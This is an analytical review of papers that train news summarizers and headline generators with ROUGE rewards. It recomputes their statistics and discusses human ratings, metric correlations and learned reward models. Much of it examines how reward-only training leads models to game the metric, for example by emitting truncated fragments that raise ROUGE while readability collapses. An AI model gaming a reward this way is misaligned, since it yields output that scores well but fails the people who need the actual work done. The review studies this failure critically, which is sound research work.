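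Paulus and colleagues give no standard errors, but they can be roughly estimated. Each model summarized every story, so the standard error depends on how much the difference between two models' scores varies from story to story. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, its average over 100 stories has a standard error of 0.15. The drop of 2.58 points is then about 17 standard errors, too large to be chance under any plausible guess. The mixed model's lead of 0.28 over maximum likelihood is less than two standard errors and could be chance. The uncertainty is larger if a few people did much of the rating. Showing the summaries side by side may also have exaggerated the drop, since a broken summary probably looks worse next to two fluent ones than alone.

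Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) re-analyzed these ratings in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between readability and relevance. They think this is partly because an unreadable summary conveys very little information. The reward-only model may therefore have scored lower on relevance because it failed to put decent facts into sentences, not because it picked worse facts. ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance.

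### Fragments that collect matches

The paper includes three models' summaries of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of a Grand Prix. The reward-only model begins with two good sentences, then writes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends in single words and stray full stops. Its summary still has the highest ROUGE-1 score, at 50.00, against 41.58 for the maximum-likelihood model and 44.00 for the mixed one. The mixed model's summary is far easier to read but still flawed. One sentence describes Button as somebody's teammate "in the 11 races in Bahrain".

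According to Paulus and colleagues, the most common readability problem in the reward-only model's output was short, truncated sentences near the end. Such fragments may raise the score because of how F1 is calculated. At an F1 of 0.44, adding a word raises the expected ROUGE-1 if the word has a better than 22% chance of matching the reference. The name of a driver in the story can exceed that threshold, and so can "in" or "has", even outside a complete sentence. A complete sentence would need other words as well, many of them less likely to match.

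This probably matters most toward the end of a summary. The main event of a news story is easy to guess, so a full sentence about it will share many words with the reference. The secondary facts that the reference mentions are harder to guess. A full sentence about the wrong one may match very little, while a few names and common words from several of them are more likely to match something.

The reward was ROUGE-L, which should be stricter because words have to match in the right order. But Lin also defined a version of ROUGE-L for texts with several sentences. It compares each output sentence separately with each reference sentence and pools the matches, so word order matters only within a sentence. For example, suppose the reference is "the council closed the bridge after the flood" and the output is "after the flood the council closed the bridge". As one sentence, the output has five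 of its eight words in the right order and scores 0.625. With a full stop after "flood", all eight words match and the score is 1.0. Under this version, splitting a text into more sentences can only relax the word-order requirement. Paulus and colleagues do not specify which version they used as the reward, so this is only a possible cause of the fragments. The standard ROUGE program also ignores punctuation, so stray full stops don't lower the final scores.

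They also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward and dropped it. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, often breaking off mid-sentence. The paper does not explain this, but the way F1 is calculated may again be the reason. At a ROUGE-2 of 0.16, adding another pair of words raises the expected score if the pair has more than an 8% chance of matching the reference summary. A model that keeps copying from the story may well exceed that, and ROUGE-2 does not penalize an unfinished last sentence.

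Paulus and colleagues don't give average output lengths for the three models that readers rated, so some of the gain of 2.86 ROUGE points could come from longer summaries, as in the length experiments by Sun and colleagues. For a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, Paulus and colleagues did cut summaries to the length of the reference before scoring them. But there they compared the mixed model with the article's opening and a system that extracts text from the article, and left out the maximum-likelihood model. Both forms of reinforcement learning also raised ROUGE on the *New York Times* stories, but no readers rated those summaries.

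### The ban on repeated three-word sequences

Earlier summarizers of this kind often repeated whole phrases. Paulus and colleagues noticed that the reference summaries almost never contain the same three-word sequence twice, so they prevented their models from repeating one. While writing, the program keeps the five most promising partial summaries. In each, it gives zero probability to any next word that would complete a three-word sequence already in that partial summary. If a summary contains "denied his 100th" and later reaches "denied his" again, the next word cannot be "100th".

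The ban applied to all three models when they generated their test summaries. It allows repeated words and word pairs but removes the long loops that readers would notice most. The study therefore cannot show how much repetition a ROUGE reward causes by itself, or whether the mixed objective reduces it.

Later papers have not always distinguished repetition from poor readability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization* (2022) both warn that using ROUGE as the only reward may cause too much repetition, and they adopt the mixed objective from Paulus and colleagues. The warning may be right, but the ratings in the study by Paulus and colleagues support only the claim about readability. *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (2018) describes the finding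 more accurately, saying that the summaries get high rewards but are not fluent. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the reward-only model out of its table of ROUGE scores because the model's summaries are hard to read.

The ban may even have produced some of the fragments. It applied only at test time, so the reward-only model was not trained under it. When the ban ruled out the model's highest-ranked next word, the program had to use another, which could break the sentence. The Button summary gives a small hint of this, since its longest run of full stops is three. A run of four would contain the same three-token sequence twice, so three is the most the ban allows if it counts punctuation, as its definition suggests. Without the ban, the model might have kept producing full stops instead of putting "In" and "And" between them. One example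 cannot settle this. Checking it would require the same model's output without the ban, which the paper does not provide.

### How a weight of 0.0016 can repair sentences

In the mixed objective, Paulus and colleagues gave the reward loss a weight of 0.9984 and the maximum-likelihood loss a weight of 0.0016, a ratio of 624 to 1. The reward-only and mixed models started from the same parameters and trained at the same learning rate, but readers rated the reward-only model 4.18 for readability and the mixed model 7.04. Unless one of the two runs was unusually lucky or unlucky, the maximum-likelihood loss made a large difference despite its small weight.

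In the references, a full stop hardly ever follows "Lewis Hamilton has". When training reaches a context like that, the maximum-likelihood loss raises the probability of the word that actually comes next and lowers the probability of a full stop. It makes this correction separately at every position in the summary. The ROUGE reward is a single number for the whole text, and it may not change at all if a sentence ends too early.

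The relative size of the two losses partly explains the puzzling weights. Self-critical training multiplies the reward loss by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is usually a small fraction. If that difference is 0.06 and the two losses would otherwise have equal influence before weighting, the ratio of the reward loss's influence to the other's falls from 624 to about 37.

The two losses also differ in how consistently they push in one direction. If finishing a sentence properly has no effect on ROUGE, the reward loss pushes toward it after some samples and away from it after others, so its total push grows only with the square root of the number of samples. The maximum-likelihood loss pushes the same way nearly every time, so its total push grows in proportion to the number of references. Even if its push is 37 times weaker per summary, it catches up after 37², or about 1,400,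 summaries, a tiny part of the training set.

This calculation is simplified and covers only habits that don't affect ROUGE. If fragments do raise the score, the reward steadily encourages them, and the maximum-likelihood loss has to outweigh that effect too. The ratings suggest that it did. The mixed model's ROUGE-1 gain was 1.29 points smaller than the reward-only model's, which fits this explanation.

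The number 0.9984 also means little outside this setup, because it depends on how each loss is calculated. Paulus and colleagues add up the losses of all the words in a summary. *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* averages the reward loss over the words instead. For a summary of 53 tokens, averaging only the reward loss would turn the ratio of 624 into about 12 without any change to the weight. Writing ROUGE as 40 instead of 0.40 would multiply the reward loss by 100. This difference in scale explains the "very high" weight better than ROUGE's shortcomings, which Scialom and colleagues take it to reflect, because a flawed reward would be a reason to give it less weight.

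Paulus and colleagues report results for only three reward weights: 0, 0.9984 and 1. Readability might have peaked at 0.99, or stayed just as good at 0.9999 with a higher ROUGE score. Other papers mostly reused 0.9984. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* used it on the same news stories, and 0.998 for headlines. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization* kept 0.9984 for BART, a model pretrained on large amounts of general text, and for how-to articles as well as news, although the sizes of the two losses could easily be different there.

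The paper also reports only one model of each kind. Reinforcement learning depends on random samples, so a second run with the same settings could have produced more fragments or fewer. The mixed model also had more training than the maximum-likelihood model, at a tenth of the earlier learning rate, and lowering the learning rate can improve a model without any reward. Continuing to train the maximum-likelihood model at the lower rate would have shown how much of the small gain in readability came from the extra training rather than the reward.

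Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021), in *RewardsOfSum*, were more careful. They chose the weight by its performance on validation data and averaged the scores of three training runs. They started with PEGASUS, a much stronger summarizer, and used three variants of reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. When they trained on all the CNN and Daily Mail data, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.58 to between 40.84 and 40.88, while ROUGE-2 fell from 18.15 to between 17.74 and 17.91. Their methods differ from self-critical training (one of them ignores every sample that scores below the greedy output), so these results don't replicate the earlier work. But the ROUGE-1 gain of 0.3 points is much smaller than the 1.57 that Paulus and colleagues got with their mixed objective, and much of that earlier gain may have depended on a weaker starting model.

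### A second set of ratings

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) reports ratings that could serve as an independent check. The ratings cover the reference summaries and summaries obtained directly from the developers of four models, including the maximum-likelihood and mixed models of Paulus and colleagues. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), which later used the data, puts the total at 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail stories.

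Crowd workers rated each summary for fluency, redundancy and overall quality of language, without judging whether it covered the right facts. Chaganty and colleagues used a three-point scale because people disagreed more on a five-point one. They dropped questions about focus, coherence and referential clarity because workers could not reliably spot such errors in short summaries. Workers first completed a ten-question tutorial, and they had to correct any summary they found fault with. Requiring corrections reduced careless work and brought the ratings closer together.

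The two papers give conflicting numbers of raters. Chaganty and colleagues refer to two or three per summary, while Böhm and colleagues refer to five.

The collection does not include the reward-only model, so it cannot be used to confirm the collapse in readability. It could still be used to test whether the mixed model writes better than the maximum-likelihood one, but Chaganty and colleagues do not report average ratings for each system. They used the ratings to study how far automatic scores can reduce the cost of human evaluation. The averages could be computed from the anonymized version of the data that they released.

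Even so, these ratings might not give a clear answer. Fluency ratings had a variance of 0.26 between summaries and 0.32 between raters of the same summary. With 500 summaries per model and two or three ratings each, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.04 points. The mixed model's lead in the earlier study, 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 10, corresponds to about 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 3. If the true difference is that small, a standard test on these ratings would detect it only about a third of the time.

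The mixed objective did not remove every broken sentence. In one published example, a summary of a story about the television series *Mad Men*, the mixed model wrote "is the end of a series of an era" and finished with a string of words about Richard Nixon that has no verb. The workers who corrected this summary rewrote nearly all of it. Chaganty and colleagues chose it as an example of a summary that got both low ratings from people and a low automatic score, so it is weak evidence of how often the model failed this badly.

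## Headline-length summaries that improved on every measure

The mixed objective improved the readability of long news summaries by an amount that could be due to chance, but readers saw a large difference in headlines. Le and colleagues trained several headline models, some with a ROUGE reward. Their best model used the reward and came first or close to first on every quality they measured. It is less clear that the reward caused this result, because the baseline was poor and two changes that involved no reward improved it about as much.

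### The task and the models

The headlines come from Gigaword, a large collection of news agency stories. *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2015) turned it into a summarization task by pairing the first sentence of each story with the story's headline. The sentences average 31 words and the headlines about 8. All text is in lower case, with # in place of every digit. A filter removes training pairs if the sentence and headline share no content words, or if the headline contains a byline, a question mark or a colon. That leaves about 3.8 million pairs.

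The test references are less clean. Two of the three that Le and colleagues print end in a byline ("by emmanuel unk" and "by amal jayasinghe"), which no model could predict from the first sentence of the story. *Selective Encoding for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2017) also reports empty headlines and one-word source sentences in the original test set. Dropping the empty headlines leaves the 1,951 pairs that most later papers use. An ordinary headline model had a ROUGE-1 of 34.04 on those pairs but 43.76 on 2,000 newly sampled pairs. Scores on the standard test set are therefore low for every model, though researchers can still use them to compare models.

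Le and colleagues' baseline is a small neural network (6.6 million parameters) that can copy words from the source sentence. They trained it with maximum likelihood and then tried two ways of improving it.

One change was to add grammatical information to the input. Some models received part-of-speech tags, some received dependency tags (which mark "ericsson" as the subject of a verb, for example), and some received both. An extra network processes the tags and passes its output to the network that processes the words. Like the baseline, the tagged models were trained with maximum likelihood, so they differ from it only in their input and in the few extra parameters needed to process the tags.

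The other was the mixed objective, with ROUGE F1 as the reward and a reward weight that rose steadily from zero to 0.82. This model was trained with the maximum-likelihood loss throughout, so when the paper describes it as trained "only" with reinforcement learning, "only" means without tags. A last group of models combined the reward with tags.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Relevance | Grammaticality |
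|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.57 | 10.29 | 2.13 | 2.47 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 30.52 | 12.13 | 3.26 | 4.19 |
| Dependency tags | 30.25 | 12.15 | 3.17 | 4.20 |
| Both kinds of tags | 30.80 | 12.30 | not rated | not rated |
| Mixed objective | 29.94 | 11.64 | 3.23 | 4.26 |
| Mixed objective and both kinds of tags | 30.76 | 12.31 | 3.45 | 4.49 |

### What the raters saw

Three annotators rated 50 samples from 0 (bad) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which model had written them. The mixed objective raised grammaticality by 1.79 points and relevance by 1.10. The published 95% confidence intervals run from ±0.13 to ±0.19. Even if these were tripled to allow for the small number of annotators, the intervals for the baseline and the mixed model would not overlap for grammaticality or relevance. Le and colleagues do not report how well the annotators agreed, but disagreement is unlikely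 to explain a gap this large.

The smaller differences are less certain. The combined model leads the mixed model by 0.23 points on grammaticality and 0.22 on relevance, but the published intervals overlap. Even a real lead could come from the second kind of tag, because the annotators did not rate the model that had both kinds of tags and no reward.

Judging by ROUGE, the reward added very little once a model had tags. With both kinds of tag, it changed ROUGE-1 from 30.80 to 30.76 and ROUGE-2 from 12.30 to 12.31. With only one kind, ROUGE-1 rose by about 0.3, but ROUGE-2 rose by 0.06 or fell by 0.07, depending on the kind. Le and colleagues suspect that tags give reinforcement learning a larger space to search. They also gave the reward a weight of only 0.4 in the combined model, which would limit its effect. Alternatively, the tags and the reward may correct the same faults.

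In one published example of these faults, the source sentence reports that the shooting down of a transport plane "has wrecked supply lines" of the Sri Lankan forces. The baseline produced only "sri lankan air force has". The mixed model produced "sri lankan air force wrecked supply lines", which is a proper headline but wrongly makes the air force the cause of the damage. Le and colleagues point out that the subject is wrong.

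In this example, the fragment scores slightly higher on ROUGE-1 than the more grammatical headline. Both share only the word "sri" with the 14-word reference, so the five-word fragment gets an F1 of 2/19 = 0.105 and the seven-word headline gets 2/21 = 0.095.

Of the 21 words in the mixed model's three published headlines, 20 appear in the source sentences in the same order. This copying may be why a ROUGE reward does less harm here than on long summaries. On average, a headline shares 4.6 different words with its source sentence, so a model can get many of its ROUGE matches by copying the main clause and leaving out the rest. Because the clause was already grammatical, it often stays grammatical after the cuts, though its meaning may change, as in the air force headline.

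### The word classes, recomputed

Le and colleagues compared the share of each word class in the outputs with its share in the references. The mean squared error fell from 10.52 for the baseline to 1.71 for the mixed model. They conclude that the models with tags or a reward are about five times closer to the references.

| Word class | References (%) | Baseline (%) | Mixed (%) | Squared gap, baseline | Squared gap, mixed |
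|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 49.0 | 43.4 | 50.0 | 31.36 | 1.00 |
| Verbs | 12.5 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Adjectives | 12.9 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 4.41 | 1.00 |
| Adverbs | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Numbers | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Determiners | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| "To" | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| Prepositions | 10.6 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 2.89 | 2.25 |
| Symbols | 4.0 | 11.3 | 1.6 | 53.29 | 5.76 |
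| Mean | | | | 10.52 | 1.71 |

Symbols account for 56% of the baseline's squared error, and nouns for another 33%. The mixed model is closer to the references in four classes (nouns, adjectives, prepositions and symbols) and slightly further from them in the other five. Some of these small shifts are probably noise. The test set has roughly 16,000 headline words, so a 14% share has a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is as large as the change in verbs.

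Without the symbols row, the mean error still falls from about 5.2 to 1.2. But this overstates the change in the words themselves, because the shares must sum to 100%. If one token in nine is a symbol, every other class gets a smaller share, even if the words are fine.

Taking symbols out of the total corrects for this. Nouns then make up 43.4/88.7 = 48.9% of the baseline's words and 49/96 = 51.0% of the references' words, so the gap shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.1. Across all eight remaining classes, the recalculated error is 1.9 for the baseline and 1.2 for the mixed model. Only the shares of nouns and verbs move closer to the references. The mixed model produced far fewer surplus symbols, but its choice among ordinary words changed much less than the drop in error from 10.52 to 1.71 suggests.

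Le and colleagues also write that the improved models produce more content words and fewer function words, which they see as consistent with the better ratings. But in their table, they count symbols as function words. Without symbols, the share of function words rises slightly, from 15.3% in the baseline to 16.0% in the mixed model, compared with 15.9% in the references.

The paper does not explain what the symbols are, and the three published baseline headlines contain none. At a rate of 11.3%, an eight-word headline would contain about one symbol on average, compared with one symbol for every three reference headlines. Stray symbols could well have lowered the baseline's grammaticality ratings too. If so, the word-class error and the ratings partly measure the same defect, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

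### Repetition and longer headlines

This study did not ban repeated three-word sequences, so it can show more about repetition than the study on long summaries, which did. The baseline's Ericsson headline contains "to sell its" twice, which the ban would have prevented.

Le and colleagues plot the repetition rate against headline length. Short headlines rarely repeat anything. The clearest result is for long headlines, where the combined model, which had both the reward and the tags, repeated the fewest words. For the mixed model without tags, they claim only that it avoided the repetition in an example where the baseline wrote "atlantis" twice in a row.

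Even that result depends on whether the plot shows averages within each length group, which they do not state. Their published formula gives a total, so a model that seldom writes long headlines could get a low figure for them even if those few were very repetitive.

The repetition rate also doesn't detect incomplete headlines, which were a problem here. "Sri lankan air force has" repeats no word, so its rate is as good as that of the complete headline from the mixed model.

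The plot of ROUGE-2 by output length is less favorable to the reward. The models with tags or a reward generally scored above the baseline, and their lead grew as headlines got longer. Above ten words, however, only the models with tags had a significant advantage, beating both the baseline and the mixed model without tags. The reward alone therefore helped least on long headlines, where an improvement would be most interesting. But long outputs are probably rare in a task whose references average eight words, and a real difference is hard to detect in a small group.

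Le and colleagues do not report average output lengths, so it is unclear how much of the 2.37-point gain in ROUGE-1 comes from longer headlines. At the baseline's F1 of 0.276, an extra word raises the expected score if it has more than a 14% chance of matching the reference, so a baseline that breaks off early could score higher by continuing. In the three published examples, the baseline produced 20 words in total and the mixed model 21, which does not suggest a large change in length.

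### A weak place to start

A ROUGE-1 of 27.57 was low for this task even by 2015 standards. *Selective Encoding for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* lists 29.55 for the first neural headline model, from 2015, and between 33 and 34 for an ordinary model with neither tags nor a reward. Every model that Le and colleagues trained scored below that ordinary model. The best system they cite reached 37.04. They say they built their code for flexibility rather than top scores, so that they could add the tags.

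The baseline's quality matters because a bad model is easy to improve, and two of the three published baseline headlines break off mid-phrase. Adding part-of-speech tags raised grammaticality by 1.72 points, adding dependency tags by 1.73, and adding the reward by 1.79. The share of symbols fell from 11.3% to 2.1%, 1.9% and 1.6% respectively. These gains are so similar that the three unrelated changes probably each fixed the same fault in the baseline's training, rather than each teaching the model the same amount of grammar.

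The course of training suggests the same thing. The tagged models pulled ahead of the baseline after about 6,000 updates, and the models with the reward also reached that level quickly. The reward's weight was only 0.06 at that point. It then rose more than tenfold, but the gap to the baseline stayed about constant. If the reward were steadily improving the headlines, the gap should have widened as its weight rose. Le and colleagues suggest that the reward loss may smooth the search and help training converge. That would be useful, but a better learning rate or another random start might have the same effect.

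The training times are also odd. One pass through the training data took 13 hours and 18 minutes for the baseline and 95 minutes less with the reward, even though the reward requires generating two extra headlines for every example. Faster convergence cannot explain this, since a pass contains the same number of updates however well the model is learning. The machine may have been busier during the baseline run, or the two runs may have differed in some other way that also affected the results. There is no way to check without repeated runs.

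Other papers applied a ROUGE reward to stronger headline models on the same data. Ayana, Shen and colleagues used minimum risk training in *Neural Headline Generation with Sentence-wise Optimization* (2016), which samples many headlines for each article and shifts probability toward those with higher scores. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) used the same idea with 16 candidates and combined it with a token-by-token loss. *A Reinforced Topic-Aware Convolutional Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2018) used self-critical training with a reward weight of 0.99.

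| Study | ROUGE-1 before | ROUGE-1 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 27.57 | 29.94 | 2.37 |
| Ayana and colleagues | 32.67 | 36.54 | 3.87 |
| *A Reinforced Topic-Aware Convolutional Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Abstractive Text Summarization* | 35.88 | 36.30 | 0.42 |
| *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* | 36.53 | 36.96 | 0.43 |

The two models that started above 35 gained less than half a point. In the last study, training for ROUGE-1 also lowered ROUGE-2, from 18.10 to 17.61. Ayana and colleagues' large gain brought their model roughly to where the strongest models in the table started. Part of that gain may come from longer summaries, since their model was rewarded for ROUGE-1 recall. On this task, Schumann and colleagues raised even F1 by several points just by copying more words.

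None of these three papers asked readers to rate the headlines, so it is unknown whether the reward makes a good headline model more grammatical. Such a model would have less to gain, because it already finishes its sentences and could not gain another 1.79 points by learning to do so.

Ayana and colleagues claim that training on ROUGE reduces repetition, based on examples. They cite headlines for a story about a road in Alaska. The maximum-likelihood model's headline ends in "Alaska, Alaska", while the model trained on ROUGE wrote "Senate passes gravel road through Alaska wildlife habitat in Alaska". The second headline reads better, but it contains "Alaska" just as often.

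### When the reward's weight reached 1

Le and colleagues chose the cap of 0.82 by testing on held-out data. Without a cap, the reward's weight reached 1 after 100,000 updates, and the model degenerated.

Even with a weight of 0.82 on the reward loss, the maximum-likelihood loss keeps a good deal of influence. The ratio of the weights is 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.6 to 1, but as with the long summaries, the small difference between two ROUGE scores shrinks the reward loss. When the headline and reference are each eight words long, one more matching word raises ROUGE-1 by 2/16 = 0.125. If that is a typical difference, the reward loss has about 0.57 times the influence of the maximum-likelihood loss. In the combined model, where the reward weight is capped at 0.4, it has about 0.08 times the influence.

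These figures are rough because the paper does not specify how it adds up the two losses or which version of ROUGE it rewards. Still, Le and colleagues gave the reward relatively little weight in their headline models. Paulus and colleagues used a ratio of 624 to 1 for their mixed model, as did *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018), from which Le and colleagues took their objective. The good ratings are evidence that a model can write grammatical headlines when trained with a lightly weighted reward, but not evidence about training on ROUGE alone, because annotators did not rate any model trained that way.

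The collapse also seems to differ from the failure on long summaries, where the model trained on the reward alone kept a high ROUGE score while producing broken sentences. The headline model apparently lost the ability to write headlines at all.

Training on ROUGE alone does not always end this way either. Ayana and colleagues got their gain of 3.87 points by training on ROUGE alone, starting from an already trained model. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* reports a validation ROUGE-1 of 36.59 with the reward alone and 36.67 with the mixture. The gap was larger for ROUGE-2, with 17.34 for the reward alone and 18.05 for the mixture, which may mean that dropping the mixture hurt phrasing more than word choice.

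The training setup is a plausible explanation for the difference. Le and colleagues trained all their models with a learning rate of 0.001 and Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. Without the maximum-likelihood loss, the remaining gradient is small and noisy, since it comes from one sampled headline per article. Adam enlarges it, so the model keeps changing about as fast as before, but nothing pulls it back toward normal sentences. Paulus and colleagues had cut their learning rate to a tenth before this stage, and Ayana and colleagues used 100 samples per article, which gives a much steadier gradient.

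Once the output is bad enough, training on the reward cannot improve it. The sampled headline and the most likely one both match almost nothing in the reference, so their scores hardly differ and the update has no useful direction. Ranzato and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to start reinforcement learning from an untrained model.

A lower learning rate or more samples might therefore have kept the model of Le and colleagues working at weights above 1. Its headlines might even have been readable, because eight words leave little room for the trailing fragments that spoiled the long summaries. Testing this would require comparing ratings of headlines from a model trained on ROUGE alone with ratings of headlines from a well-trained baseline.

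## Replacing ROUGE with other rewards and asking readers again

Combining the maximum-likelihood loss with a ROUGE reward limits the damage that the reward can do to sentences, but the model still learns from a flawed score. Three papers from 2019 each replace ROUGE with a different reward and report human comparisons between the new summaries and those of ROUGE-trained systems.

### Picking the best of five summaries

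Reinforcement learning compares summaries of the same article, so Böhm and colleagues first checked whether the summaries with the best ROUGE scores are also the ones people like best. They used Chaganty and colleagues' crowd ratings of five summaries (four by models, plus the reference) for each of 500 news stories. They counted a summary as good if its average overall-quality rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the top two for its story.

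| Automatic score | Rank correlation with ratings | Top-scored summaries that are good | Good summaries among the top-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 39.0% | 42.6% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.311 | 40.9% | 44.6% |
| Similarity of BERT encodings | 0.312 | 44.0% | 48.4% |

BERT is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. Even when the scoring used BERT, fewer than half of the top-scored summaries were good.

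The ROUGE figures are close to chance. In every row, the last column is about 1.09 times the one before it, as one would expect if each score was used to pick two summaries per story and the average story had 1.83 good ones. In that case, picking two of the five at random would be right 1.83/5 = 37% of the time, compared with 39% for ROUGE-1 and 92% for perfect picks. The positive correlations probably come mostly from bad summaries. Böhm and colleagues found that summaries with the highest possible rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 as those with lower ratings.

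Part of this comes from how the ratings were collected. Chaganty and colleagues showed raters only the summary, without the story, and asked about its language. ROUGE is mainly meant to measure content, so these results show that it is a poor guide to good writing, but not that it measures content badly. Böhm and colleagues also don't explain how they handled the reference summary, which would get a perfect ROUGE score against itself.

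ROUGE does better when raters judge content. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers checked which facts from the reference could be inferred from each summary, for 25 systems and 100 stories from the same news dataset. ROUGE scores strongly indicated which summaries of a story were better, especially for systems that copy whole sentences. But this kind of rating also measures overlap with the reference, which favors ROUGE. The expert ratings in SummEval are a more neutral test. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) reports how well ROUGE-1 correlated with these ratings for individual summaries. With one reference per story, the correlation was 0.19 for relevance and 0.08 for fluency. With eleven references, these rose to 0.36 and 0.15.

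### Why a good ranking of systems is not enough

Low correlations like these can coexist with a good record at ranking whole systems, because the two are calculated differently. Bhandari and colleagues give both definitions:

summary-level correlation = average over articles of corr(scores, ratings) across the systems' summaries of that article

system-level correlation = corr(each system's average score, each system's average rating)

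In the made-up example below, readers always give system A a 3, system B a 2 and system C a 1.

| ROUGE score | A | B | C | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Article 2 | 30 | 50 | 40 | −0.5 |
| Article 3 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Average score | 43.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 1.0 |

The system-level correlation is 1.0, but the summary-level correlation, averaged over the first three rows, is only 0.33. Chaganty and colleagues found a real case of this in question answering. ROUGE-L ranked the systems well, but for one system its correlation with correctness across individual answers was only 0.31. Of 1,455 different answers, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5, while only 1.3% were wrong and scored above it.

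Self-critical training compares two summaries of the same article, so each comparison stays within one row of the table. On article 2, it would push a model away from A's summary, which readers prefer, and toward B's. Böhm and colleagues write that ROUGE's poor performance at this level "severely misleads" the training, but a low correlation alone does not prove that. If the errors were random, they would largely cancel over the course of training, as they do in the bottom row, and would only slow the learning.

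The harmful errors are those that always go in the same direction, such as extra matches for trailing fragments. Comparing existing systems will not reveal this problem if none of them writes such fragments. Chaganty and colleagues mention an early case from the Document Understanding Conferences, where developers tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but human ratings hardly improved.

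Even ROUGE's good record at ranking systems depends on large differences between them. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked only at pairs of systems whose scores differ by the small margins usual in papers. For these pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was close to zero. A ROUGE gain of a few tenths of a point, such as the one Parnell and colleagues got with PEGASUS, is therefore very weak evidence of better summaries.

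The gap between the two levels also appears with other metrics. *References Matter* (2025) reports that automatic scores in general do better on systems than on single summaries in SummEval. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports a similar gap for LLM judges. On single comparisons, the median judge's agreement with human votes was only 0.217, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but two of the five judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as people did. An LLM judge that ranks systems well could therefore still be an unreliable reward.

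### A reward learned from ratings

Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the same ratings. BERT encodes the story and the summary, and a small neural network turns the two encodings into a score r. The model never needs a reference. Five summaries per story give ten pairs, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the human preference in each pair:

P(A is better than B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

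If A's score is 1 higher than B's, this comes to 73%. On stories held out from training, the learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.505 with the ratings, and 55.6% of its top-scored summaries were good. This is far better than ROUGE, but well short of the 92% that perfect picks would reach.

The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the summaries for both training and testing came from the same four models and the reference. The network could therefore do well partly by recognizing a summary's source, which would not help it judge the output of a new system. The ratings also covered only language, so the network had no direct way to learn which facts matter.

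Crowd ratings can be an unreliable basis for a reward. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that the same LLM judge had a correlation of 0.55 with SummEval's experts but 0.04 with its crowd workers, whose ratings varied mainly with the source article, not the system that wrote the summary. A reward model can't learn from such ratings how to choose between summaries. Chaganty and colleagues had trained their workers and made them correct faulty summaries, which may be why those workers' ratings contained a usable signal. Later projects learned rewards from far larger sets of preferences.

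### Three systems that copy sentences

For the first reader test, Böhm and colleagues used their reward in NeuralTD, a system that builds a summary by copying sentences from the story. They compared NeuralTD with two systems trained on ROUGE, Refresh and ExtAbsRL. Refresh, from *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2018), combines a ROUGE reward with maximum likelihood. ExtAbsRL, from *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* by Chen and Bansal, normally selects sentences and then rewrites them, but for this test it only selected them.

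Five people rated summaries of 30 stories from 1 to 3, considering how informative and concise they were.

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average rating | Rated best | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | Learned from ratings | 39.6 | 2.52 | 70.0% | 85.6 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 33.3% | 83.4 |
| ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 6.7% | 94.5 |

Readers ranked the systems in the reverse of their ROUGE order, and all the differences in ratings are statistically significant. But this doesn't show that the reward made the difference, because the systems have little in common. NeuralTD trains afresh on each story it summarizes. It also gets a bonus for choosing any of the story's first three sentences, and Böhm and colleagues set the bonus's size by reading summaries and judging their quality. The ratings of the two ROUGE-trained systems differ by 0.61 points,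 more than twice NeuralTD's lead over Refresh, so features other than the type of reward clearly matter a lot.

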